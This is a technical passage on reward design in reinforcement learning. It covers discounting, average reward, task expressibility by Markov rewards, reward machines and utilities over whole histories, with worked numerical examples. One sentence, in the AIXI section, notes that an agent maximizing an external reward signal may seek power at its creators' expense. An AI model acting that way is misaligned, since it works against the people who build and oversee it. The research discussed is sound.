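- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies lead to exactly the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
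- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "$a$, then policy $\Pi$" to "$a$, then policy $\Omega$" exactly when it prefers $\Pi$ to $\Omega$ for the lottery over next states that $a$ produces.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows $\Pi$ for $n$ steps and $\Omega$ afterwards, the utility approaches that of following $\Pi$ forever as $n$ grows.

Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$. By dynamic consistency, the utility of a plan before the action and its expected utility after the action rank all the continuing policies identically. As with memorylessness, they can then differ only by a positive affine transformation, so

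$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,E\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking $a$ and then following $\Pi$. The constant in the transformation is the reward, and the positive multiplier is the discount.

Only horizon continuity limits the size of the multiplier, and it concerns the long run, so the "discount" may exceed 1 for some actions. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path has an even chance at each step of slipping to the middle path, after which it jumps to the low path. Let the reward for trying be 25, the discount 1.2, and the utility after slipping 80. The utility $U$ of this plan then satisfies $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$, so $U = 182.5$. The discounted rewards would add up to infinity if the agent never slipped, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

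Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein earlier derived almost the same equation with a discount of at most 1. They assumed that the agent has preferences over all sequences of events and that utilities are bounded, so the discount cannot exceed 1, because repeating a step with a larger discount would push utilities beyond any bound. Pitis replies that many of these sequences are impossible. For example, a chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues, whose goals do cover impossible histories, limit the discount to between 0 and 1 in the axiom itself. A designer who wants a discount above 1 must therefore accept an axiom like memorylessness instead, and check that the expected return is finite in the given environment.

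### The optimizing MDP

A fixed discount can still give the right answer about the best policy. Pitis proves that for any $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is exactly one reward function whose optimal values equal the true optimal utilities, for every state and every action in it. He calls the resulting model the optimizing MDP. Its reward is

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,E\big[U^*(s')\big],$$

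where $U^*(s,a)$ is the utility of taking $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. On the cliff, the best utilities are 100, 80 and 70 for the low, middle and high paths. Staying on the high path for one step before jumping is worth 60, so its reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, as in the second column of the last table. An agent that maximizes these rewards will correctly jump down to the low path.

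But to calculate the rewards, the designer needs $U^*$, which already determines the best actions. For example, when $\gamma = 0$, each action's reward is its optimal utility, so the agent only has to pick the action with the largest reward. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed discount is possible, but it doesn't make the reward easier to find.

The fixed discount may also rank worse policies incorrectly. Pitis gives a general formula for the difference between value and utility. If the agent stays in one state forever, it becomes

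$$\text{true loss} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\Gamma} \times \text{loss according to the model},$$

where loss means the shortfall compared with the best policy. According to the optimizing MDP with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the high path loses $70 - (-30) = 100$ and staying on the middle path loses $80 - (-20) = 100$. The true losses are 20 and 80. An agent that learns the best policy never has to choose between these two. An agent with limited memory or training time might, and it would then get no warning from the rewards that one failure is four times as bad as the other.

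### Tasks that never end

Pitis objects to using the *same* discount everywhere. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues reject discounting itself for continuing tasks (those with no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre).

In such tasks, a policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value in *every* state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose a separate action for each state. But large problems have too many states for that, so agents use function approximation, in which a limited number of parameters determines the behaviour in all states. The agent may then be unable to represent an optimal policy, and each policy it can represent may be better than the others in some states and worse in others.

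Consider a cooling system that makes one decision each day and one each night but cannot tell day from night. Setting X saves 1 unit of energy by day and none at night, and setting Y saves none by day and 1.1 at night. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, the values are:

| Setting | Value starting by day | Value starting at night | Average saving per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| always X | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
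| always Y | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

X is better if we start by day, and Y is better if we start at night. Neither is best in every state, although Y saves more energy in the long run.

We could rank the settings by their value on the day the system starts. Naik and colleagues reject this ranking because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a life that may go on indefinitely, and because the agent may never see its starting state again. This is a good reason not to use the ranking if the designer cares about long-run savings, but the ranking still exists. A designer who really values early savings more has a well-defined objective, and by the Markov Reward Theorem it can be consistent. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The paper's argument is aimed at designers who use a discount for convenience in tasks where they do not want one.

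For those designers, Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run and $r_\pi(s)$ is its expected reward there. Every policy gets a single number under mild conditions, so any two are comparable, including policies that the agent represents only approximately.

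If we average the discounted values of the states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, we get $\bar r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. For setting X, the average of 5.26 and 4.74 is 5, which is $0.5/0.1$, and for Y it is 5.5. The discount therefore doesn't affect which policy has the highest average.

The discount still matters in practice. Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, rather than maximizing the average of that value over states. Naik and colleagues give an example in which going left brings a reward of 1 immediately and going right brings a reward of 2 later. Suppose both routes lead back to the start after five steps, and the reward of 2 comes on the last step. Going right earns twice as much on average, but such an algorithm will choose it only if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.84$. If the loops take 100 steps, the discount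 has to be above 0.993, so the common choice of 0.99 leads the agent to take the smaller reward.

In a finite MDP there is always a discount high enough for the two objectives to agree on a best policy. How high it must be depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer usually doesn't know, and many learning algorithms become unstable as the discount approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives (2025)* adds that approximate methods can fail when the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, becomes too small. In the earlier example of working and investing, investing at once was worth 18 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and working for one more step first was worth 4.4% less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are 198 and 197.02, a difference of only 0.5%, so errors of 1% in the estimated values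 could easily lead to the wrong action.

Average reward ignores anything that happens for only a limited time. A robot that stands idle for a year and then works perfectly has the same average as one that works perfectly from the start. Bowling and colleagues' way of comparing policies avoids this problem, and it satisfies the axioms even without discounting. When there is no discounting, it ranks the policy with the higher average first. If two averages are equal, the ranking depends on the *bias*, the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its average, provided that this total converges and differs between the policies. If one robot earns 1 on every step and another earns 0 for the first ten steps and 1 afterwards, their biases are 0 and −10, so the first ranks higher.

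### Discounts that change

Discounts can also depend on how far away a reward is. Many people would rather have \$110 in 101 days than \$100 in 100 days, but after 100 days they would rather take the \$100 than wait another day. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting describes this by multiplying the value of every delayed reward by an extra factor. If that factor is 0.8 and there is no other discounting, the \$110 is worth \$88 in advance and the \$100 is worth \$80. On the 100th day, the \$100 is immediate and therefore worth \$100, while the \$110 is still worth \$88.

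*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes (2026)* treats the discount as a variable with its own equation, so the discount can be constant, state-dependent or quasi-hyperbolic. This makes such preferences easier to write down, but not consistent over time. If the agent applies the extra factor afresh at every decision, it will abandon its own plan on the 100th day, which violates Pitis's dynamic consistency. This conflict does not arise if the discount depends only on the current state and action, as on the cliff.

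A discount may also vary for reasons unrelated to preferences. Learning algorithms often update the value of a state using their own estimate of the next state's value, so errors in one estimate spread to others. A lower discount limits this effect but gives less weight to distant rewards. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that if the real goal is an undiscounted or long-term total, the discount makes estimation more reliable and is not part of the goal. They therefore train a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

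If the network is trained to reduce the difference between the value of a state and the estimate based on the next one, it can do so just by lowering the discount, which multiplies the later estimate, without learning anything about the states. In a navigation task, the discounts trained this way fell to about 0.911 and were almost identical in all 2,048 test states. Wang and colleagues instead trained the network to match returns over several steps, calculated with a separate discount that the network could not immediately change. The average discount was then about 0.971, and the variation between states was roughly fifteen times as large.

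They compared this method with a fixed discount of 0.99 on simulated robots, using soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with five runs per method. A humanoid robot's average score rose from 5,371 to 6,908. A simpler rule, which lowers the discount when two value estimates disagree, reached 6,606, so most of the improvement did not require the new training method. A four-legged robot's average score rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but the results varied widely between runs. In a four-week trial with about a million users of the delivery company JD Logistics, coupons chosen with the method led to more orders per user than those chosen with the standard algorithm, at almost the same overall discount rate on purchases. In all these cases, the learned discounts helped the agent estimate long-term results, so a low discount in some state does not mean that the designer cares less about what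 happens after it.

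## Finding a reward for a known environment, and adding memory when none exists

Break-even questions require no knowledge of the environment, but they do require many careful judgements about lotteries. A designer who knows the environment exactly can start from something simpler, such as a list of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues show how to compute a Markov reward that expresses such a list, or determine that none exists. If none exists, the designer can often make one possible by adding a record of the past to the state.

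### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues start with an MDP that has no reward function yet. They treat the discount factor and the start state as part of the environment, and consider only deterministic policies that depend on the present state. Four states and three actions therefore allow $3^4 = 81$ policies. A task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy outside the set is unacceptable.
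- An ordering of policies. The designer may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a given length. For example, the designer might rank trajectories that safely reach the goal in under thirty steps above all others.

A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their expected returns from the start state have the same order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

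A reward function can be held to either of two standards for a set of acceptable policies. The stricter standard requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest expected return and every other policy to have a lower one. The looser standard requires only that every acceptable policy have a higher expected return than every unacceptable one, so some acceptable policies may do better than others.

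Suppose a guard robot makes one round each morning and one each afternoon, checking either the north gate or the south gate on each round. Policy NS checks the north gate in the morning and the south gate in the afternoon. If the owner wants the north gate checked at least once a day, NN, NS and SN are acceptable and SS is not. A reward of 1 for each check of the north gate gives these policies daily totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable policy ranks above SS. But no Markov reward can make all three acceptable policies, and only those, optimal. If NN and NS tie, the afternoon choice doesn't affect the return after a morning at the north gate. A Markov reward cannot depend on what the robot did in the morning, so the afternoon choice doesn't affect the return after a morning at the south gate either, and SS ties with SN.

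The looser standard is enough for an owner who only wants an acceptable result, because the best policy is always in the set. But it favours NN, so an owner who doesn't want to favour any of the three needs the stricter standard.

### Tasks without a Markov reward

In the errand example, suppose that the ditch no longer ends the trip and that a robot in the ditch can call for help or stay silent. The dispatcher accepts only the policy of taking the street and calling for help if in the ditch. No reward can make this policy better than taking the street and staying silent if in the ditch. A robot that takes the street never reaches the ditch, so both policies lead to the same history. Pitis's axiom on unrealizable actions excludes such preferences.

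Bowling and colleagues see such failures as a reason not to define goals as policies, because the agent could achieve its goal only by experiencing something impossible. The dispatcher may still have a good reason to want a robot that calls for help, such as suspecting that the street is not entirely safe. That suspicion belongs in the transition probabilities. If the street leads to the ditch even once in a thousand trips, a reward for calling for help separates the two policies.

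The other counterexample doesn't depend on unreachable states. The owner of the guard robot now wants it to check both gates every day, so NS and SN are acceptable and NN and SS are not. Let $m_N$ be the total discounted reward from all mornings if the robot always checks the north gate in the morning, and define $m_S$, $a_N$ and $a_S$ in the same way for the south gate and the afternoons. The robot's choices do not affect whether morning or afternoon comes next, so the value of NS is simply $m_N + a_S$. Therefore

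$$V(NS) + V(SN) = m_N + a_S + m_S + a_N = V(NN) + V(SS).$$

If NS and SN were both better than NN and SS, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. The task therefore has no Markov reward under either standard.

This calculation assumes that the actions do not affect which states the robot visits, but Abel and colleagues state that the task remains inexpressible for every choice of transition probabilities and every discount. This follows from a standard fact about MDPs. If a policy is not optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state makes it at least as good from every state and better from some. Suppose NS and SN were both better than NN and SS. Changing NS in a single state gives NN or SS, which are worse from the start state, so NS must be optimal from every state. The same is true of SN. But then both gates are optimal choices at both times of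 day, so NN and SS are also optimal, which contradicts the assumption that they are worse.

Abel and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a set of policies is expressible only if we can get from any policy in it to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The task "always move in the same direction" in a grid fails this test because its four policies differ from one another in every square. A set of just two policies that differ in two states also fails. Abel and Ho restate the result as though every finite environment had an inexpressible set. This is slightly too broad, because a reward of 1 for every acceptable action always works in an environment with only one state.

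### Solving for the reward

For a given policy $\pi$, the designer can calculate the probability $p_t(s,a)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ after $t$ steps. The expected number of times it does so, with later times discounted, is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots$$

The expected return is then $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. This is linear in the unknown rewards $R(s,a)$, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. We can therefore find the rewards with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Abel and colleagues require every acceptable policy to beat the unacceptable ones by at least $\varepsilon$, and maximize $\varepsilon$. Under the stricter standard, they also require the acceptable policies to tie. The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because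 otherwise we could increase $\varepsilon$ indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards. If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive, the program has found a suitable reward, and if it is zero, none exists.

The guard robot example here covers a single day without discounting. If the owner wants the robot to check the north gate at least once, under the looser standard, the program assigns 1 to each north gate check and −1 to each south gate check. Each acceptable policy then beats SS by at least 2. If the owner wants the robot to check both gates, NS can beat NN by at least $\varepsilon$ only if $a_S - a_N \ge \varepsilon$, and SN can beat SS by at least $\varepsilon$ only if $a_N - a_S \ge \varepsilon$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, which is impossible because $\varepsilon$ is positive, so the program reports that no reward exists.

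The program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With 81 policies, of which two are acceptable, the fringe contains at most 16 of the other 79. This is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The constraints ensure that the optimal policy is acceptable, so the sequence of improvements must pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one.

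The same method works for orderings of policies and, more simply, for orderings of trajectories, whose returns are also linear in the rewards. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the task description, but that description can be very long. Twenty states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion policies, too many to rank by hand. An ordering of trajectories, like any ranking without lotteries, does not determine how to choose between risky policies.

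The calculation also becomes hard if the designer can use only a few reward values, for example when people assign rewards as grades. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward exists is then NP-hard, so an efficient method for deciding it would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Their proof uses rewards of 0 and 1 to encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One such condition is "at least one of A, B and C is true".

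In the encoding, the agent makes a single choice and then ends up in one of several final states. One option leads to a state called "zero" and another to a state called "one". The designer prefers the second, so the rewards in these states must be 0 and 1. Each variable has two final states, "true" and "false", and an option that leads to either with equal probability. The designer ranks this option strictly between the first two, so exactly one of the variable's states has a reward of 1. For the condition on A, B and C, an option leads to one of their three "true" states at random, and the designer ranks it above "zero", so at least one of the three must have a reward of 1. Any reward that satisfies the ranking therefore gives a solution to the puzzle. If fractions are allowed, a reward of 0.5 in all the variables' states satisfies the whole ranking without giving a solution.

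### One reward for several environments

A designer may want one reward to work in several environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues combine the constraints from all the environments into one linear program, which can again be solved to find a reward or show that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

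In one example, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random and can press button A or button B. The task is to press A in room 1 and B in room 2. In one building, A keeps the agent where it is and B sends it to the other room, so an agent that does its task ends up staying in room 1. In the other building, the buttons' effects are reversed, so the agent ends up staying in room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first building and room 2 must have the higher reward in the second.

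This example works only if rewards depend on states alone. If they can depend on actions, a reward for pressing the right button in each room works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, and one is easy to construct for orderings of policies. Suppose the guard robot makes one round a day, at a random time. Its owner thinks it best to check the north gate whatever the time, worst never to check it, and equally good to check it only on morning rounds or only on afternoon rounds. If mornings and afternoons are equally likely, checking the gate must earn the same extra reward at both times. If mornings are twice as likely as afternoons, checking it must earn twice as much extra reward in the afternoon, so no single reward works in both cases.

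A designer who defines a task by its policies therefore needs to know the agent's environment. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the designer's preferences are over histories instead, so the same reward is right in every environment.

### Random tasks and a grid world

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies and ran their linear program on them. Each data point used 200 sets, mostly of two policies in an environment with four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. They varied six features of the environment or the task, and in nearly every case some sets could not be expressed by any reward. More sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the stricter one. The proportion of expressible sets fell as the sets contained more policies or the policies differed more from one another, though they warn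 that such trends may be specific to the environments they used.

The condition about changing one state at a time explains much of this. Each of the 81 policies differs in exactly one state from only 8 of the other 80, so nine out of ten random pairs are inexpressible regardless of the transition probabilities. That proportion need not hold for real goals, because people rarely want two unrelated policies but none of the policies that combine their actions.

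In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the linear program to design a reward for a learning agent. The environment was the grid world with the goal and the fire, and the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.35 on every move. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable set. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire aims in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress, and it never aims directly towards the goal. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step.

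Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned one of the two policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended up with slightly different behaviour. Both differences are expected. The usual reward has a different optimum, so learning a different policy from it is not a mistake. The designer had to know the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies to calculate the designed reward, so that reward already contains a lot of information about the answer.

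### Remembering the first action

The owner who wants the robot to check both gates can get a Markov reward by including in the afternoon state which gate the robot checked in the morning. "South after north" and "south after south" are then different transitions, so the robot can receive a reward of 1 in the afternoon for checking the gate it has not yet checked, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policies are exactly those that check both gates. Adding the morning's gate to the state removes the goal's violation of temporal γ-indifference.

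Both the robot and the owner need this record. Suppose only the owner keeps it and sends the reward to the robot. NS and SN still earn more than NN and SS, but the robot can't tell why checking the south gate in the afternoon sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. A method that estimates one value for that action will average the two cases.

The vNM axioms guarantee a reward defined on the whole history, so the practical question is how much of that history the reward must depend on.

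### Reward machines

For many tasks, the agent only has to know which stage it has reached. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) represent the stages with a small diagram called a reward machine, which has a finite set of states separate from the environment's. The machine starts in an initial state. A function detects events in the environment, such as "the agent has picked up the coffee". Each event can move the machine to another state, and the machine's state determines which rewards the agent receives.

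Their main example is an office where a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The machine has two ordinary states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet | picks up coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee yet | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| has coffee | reaches the desk | end | 1 |
| has coffee | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |

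The robot earns 1 for arriving at the desk with coffee and nothing for arriving without it, so the reward is Markov in the pair of position and machine state but not in position alone. A policy may use both. The dispatcher's rule that a delivery counts only after a scan also needs only two machine states, one for before the scan and one for after.

A reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. More generally, reward machines can express rewards that divide histories into finitely many classes, provided that regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can describe those classes. Examples of such patterns are "coffee, then mail, then the desk" and "three visits to the desk". The machine needs a few states to count the three visits. But a finite machine cannot count visits without limit, so it cannot reward each visit according to the total number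 so far.

The designer can show the agent the reward machine itself, not just the rewards it outputs. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to help the agent learn more from each step. When the robot walks down a corridor without coffee, it can also calculate the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced if it had been carrying coffee, and learn from both cases. In their experiments, methods that used the machine's structure needed less experience and often found better policies. Abel and Ho list reward machines among the notations that can express more than Markov rewards on the original state can, while still allowing dynamic programming.

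### A square-root utility

Some goals depend on a quantity from the past rather than on a stage. Suppose a designer values a total of $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, a concave utility in which each additional unit adds less than the one before. There is no discounting, and the agent can take a sure 3 or an even chance of 0 or 7. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure 3 is better, because its utility is $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ and the gamble's expected utility is $\tfrac12\sqrt7 \approx 1.32$. If it has already earned 100, the gamble is better, because its expected utility is $\tfrac12(\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{107}) \approx 10.172$ and the sure 3 gives $\sqrt{103} \approx 10.149$. The square root is almost a straight line between 100 and 107, so the gamble's higher average of 3.5 outweighs the effect of concavity.

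The choice is the same in both cases, but the best action depends on the earlier earnings. No policy that uses only the present state can choose the best action in both cases, and no Markov reward on that state can express the goal. The designer's preferences still satisfy the vNM axioms, because the designer maximizes an expected utility.

We can obtain a Markov reward by adding the running total to the state. When the agent earns $r$, its new reward is

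$$\sqrt{\text{total} + r} - \sqrt{\text{total}}.$$

These rewards add up to the square root of the final total minus the square root of the initial one. The expected rewards for the two options are:

| Earned so far | Sure 3 | Even chance of 0 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.732 | 1.323 |
| 3.125 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.149 | 0.172 |

The agent should take the sure 3 if it has earned less than 3.125 and gamble if it has earned more. Taking the square root of each reward separately would express a different goal, in which four payments of 1 are worth twice as much as one payment of 4.

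Not every concave utility needs this extra state. Let the utility of a total $G$ be $1 - 2^{-G}$. If the agent earns $r$ first and $G$ afterwards, then

$$1 - 2^{-(r+G)} = (1 - 2^{-r}) + 2^{-r}\,(1 - 2^{-G}).$$

This has the form that the Markov Reward Theorem requires, with a reward of $1 - 2^{-r}$ and a discount of $2^{-r}$, as long as no payment is negative. Past earnings multiply everything that follows by the same positive number, so they never change the best action. An agent with this utility prefers the sure 3 even if it has already earned 100. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Marthe and colleagues that, in undiscounted tasks with a time limit, linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimize without extra state.

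### Stock and discounting

With discounting, the running total needs an adjustment. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent has just received 9, the next reward $r$ adds only $0.9r$ to the return. The return so far is therefore $9 + 0.9r = 0.9\,(10 + r)$. From the agent's new position, the 9 it already has is worth as much as 10 now. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this adjusted total the stock, and update it after every reward:

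$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The stock plus the return still to come always equals the overall total divided by $\gamma^t$. The agent can use this sum in place of the overall total, provided that the utility function $f$ ranks lotteries in the same way when we multiply all outcomes by $\gamma$. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that $f$ has this property exactly if there is a number $\alpha$ such that

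$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$$

for every $c$. The number must be above 0 and at most 1, and below 1 if $\gamma$ is. They then extend the reward construction of Bowling and colleagues to this setting. The agent should receive $\alpha f(c_{t+1}) - f(c_t) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$ at each step and discount these new rewards by $\alpha$.

For the square root, $\alpha = \sqrt\gamma$, and the reward simplifies to $\sqrt{c_t + r_{t+1}} - \sqrt{c_t}$, as before, so only the discount changes. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.81$ and the agent starts with no stock, then receives 4 and then 5. The new rewards are 2 and 0.930, and with a discount of 0.9 they add up to 2.837, which is the square root of the original discounted return, $4 + 0.81 \times 5 = 8.05$.

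For discounted tasks that never end, their guarantee also requires the slope of $f$ to be bounded. The slope of the square root is infinite at zero, so the guarantee covers it only in tasks with a time limit. Using $\sqrt{1+x}$ instead would bound the slope but violate the scaling condition. Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether the slope condition is necessary, but they give an example in which a utility with a jump makes the method fail.

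The designer can also use the initial stock as an instruction. Suppose each apple gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, the designer can start the stock at −3 and use the utility $f(x) = -|x|$, which is highest at zero. An initial stock of −2 makes the same agent collect two. Keramati and Gutkin had earlier designed a reward by hand for a model of animals that try to keep their internal state near a target. The general formula produces the same reward.

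Ordinary dynamic programming therefore works on these rewards, but Ávila Pires and colleagues also develop a distributional version. For each state and stock, it stores the whole distribution of future returns instead of the expected value. A designer can then evaluate one policy under several utilities without recomputing the returns. It can also optimize a few goals that violate the vNM axioms and that no reward can express, even when the state includes the stock.

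### What the extra state costs

Suppose a robot can be in 100 positions. Adding a record of whether it has scanned the parcel gives 200 states. Adding a five-state reward machine instead gives 500, and adding a running total that can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000 gives 100,100. With discounting, the stock can take too many values for a table to be practical, so the agent has to learn a function of the stock that also works for values it hasn't encountered.

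Ávila Pires and colleagues did this with a neural network that receives the stock as an additional input. They trained it with random initial stocks in a small grid world, with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and then tested it on particular target returns. Over 30 training runs, the average return was 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for a target of 3 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In a version with a discount of 0.5 and only the positive reward, the agent learned to hit smaller targets by collecting the reward later, since a reward of 2 is worth 1 on the second step and 0.5 on the third.

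The video game Pong was harder. The agent had to reach a chosen difference between its own score and its opponent's, which sometimes meant letting the opponent score. It got close to most targets, with 1.90 for a target of 2 and −3.97 for a target of −4, but reached only 2.26 when the target was 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues think the agent had too little experience with high scores.

They could obtain these results only by editing the stock in recorded games. The ball's movement does not depend on the stock, so a recorded sequence of play is valid for any initial stock. The program can then recalculate the later stocks from the rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues' robot can learn about carrying coffee from a walk without coffee for the same reason. As long as the extra state affects only the rewards, adding it need not multiply the experience needed by the number of values it can take. But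 the experience must still include the situations that matter for each value, as the failure at 4 suggests.

Discounting causes a further difficulty because it reduces the effect of later points on the return. The agent acted 15 times a second with a discount of 0.997, so a point that came after 25 seconds changed the return by only 0.32, and one that came after a minute changed it by 0.07. Ávila Pires and colleagues cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because later actions hardly affected whether the agent reached its target.

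### Utilities over whole histories

At the other extreme, AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that remembers everything. It considers every environment a computer program can describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximizes expected discounted reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole history. One motive is safety, since an agent that maximizes an external reward signal may seek power at its creators' expense, and a designer might prefer to specify the goal directly.

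Some goals have no optimal policy when the history is infinite. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ has a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing it gives 0. No policy is therefore optimal. To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change it only by an arbitrarily small amount, and prove that an optimal policy then exists. Discounted sums of bounded rewards always meet this requirement.

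The designer must also decide what value to give an unfinished history. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. This can be interpreted to mean that the agent dies at that point and receives no further reward, or that it does not know what happens next. For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, this rule gives a discounted sum of rewards the same value as the death interpretation does.

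They can differ if the lowest reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action has a reward of 1, and a risky action has a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of ending the history before the agent receives it. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always choosing the risky action is worth only $2/3$. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing the risky action is worth $4/3$. The best action therefore depends on how the end of the history is interpreted, even though the rewards are the same.

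Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the end of predictions with death, and they concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. But the cautious rule has a computational advantage. If the utility is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the best achievable expected utility from below. That program can keep improving its estimate forever, but in general it cannot determine how close the estimate is to the true value.

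## Goals that break the expected-utility axioms

With enough memory, any goal that amounts to maximizing the expected utility of histories has a Markov reward, but some goals do not have this form. Any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives each history a single return. The expected return of a lottery over histories is the probability-weighted average of these returns, so an equal mixture of two lotteries has an expected return halfway between theirs. If a goal ranks the mixture above both lotteries or below both, no reward can reproduce its policy ordering.

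### Mean minus variance

A designer who wants reliable results might score a policy by the mean of its return minus the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A sure 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The independence axiom requires these two options to remain tied when each is mixed half and half with a sure 2, but under this score they don't. The sure 0 becomes an even chance of 0 or 2, which still scores 0. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of 0 and a 75% chance of 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores 0.75.

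Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal of this kind but attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, and they conclude that enlarging the state solves the problem.

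Suppose a policy's score is its mean total reward minus 4 times the variance. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 as the second. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. If the state includes the first reward, the designer can make the best policy optimal by rewarding the agent for choosing the opposite. A third policy chooses 1 after a 0 and tosses a coin after a 1. Its total is 1 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25, so it also scores $1.25 - 4 \times 0.1875 = 0.5$. Its lottery is an equal mixture of the other two policies' lotteries, so any reward must place it halfway between them, but the goal ranks it equal to the worse one. The larger state therefore restores an optimal policy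 but not the policy ordering, which Bowling and colleagues' Assumption 4 requires.

An optimal policy can be restored in this way in general, but at a price. Let $x$ be the total, $m$ its mean and $\lambda$ the penalty, so that the score is $E[x] - \lambda E[x^2] + \lambda m^2$. For any number $y$, $m^2$ is at least $2ym - y^2$, with equality when $y = m$. Replacing $m^2$ by this expression turns the score into the expected value of the utility

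$$(1 + 2\lambda y)\,x - \lambda x^2,$$

minus a constant. If $y$ is the mean of the best policy, every policy that maximizes this expected utility also maximizes the original score. In the example $y = 1$, and the totals 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, 5 and 2. The designer has to know the best policy's mean to write down the utility, and that mean differs between environments.

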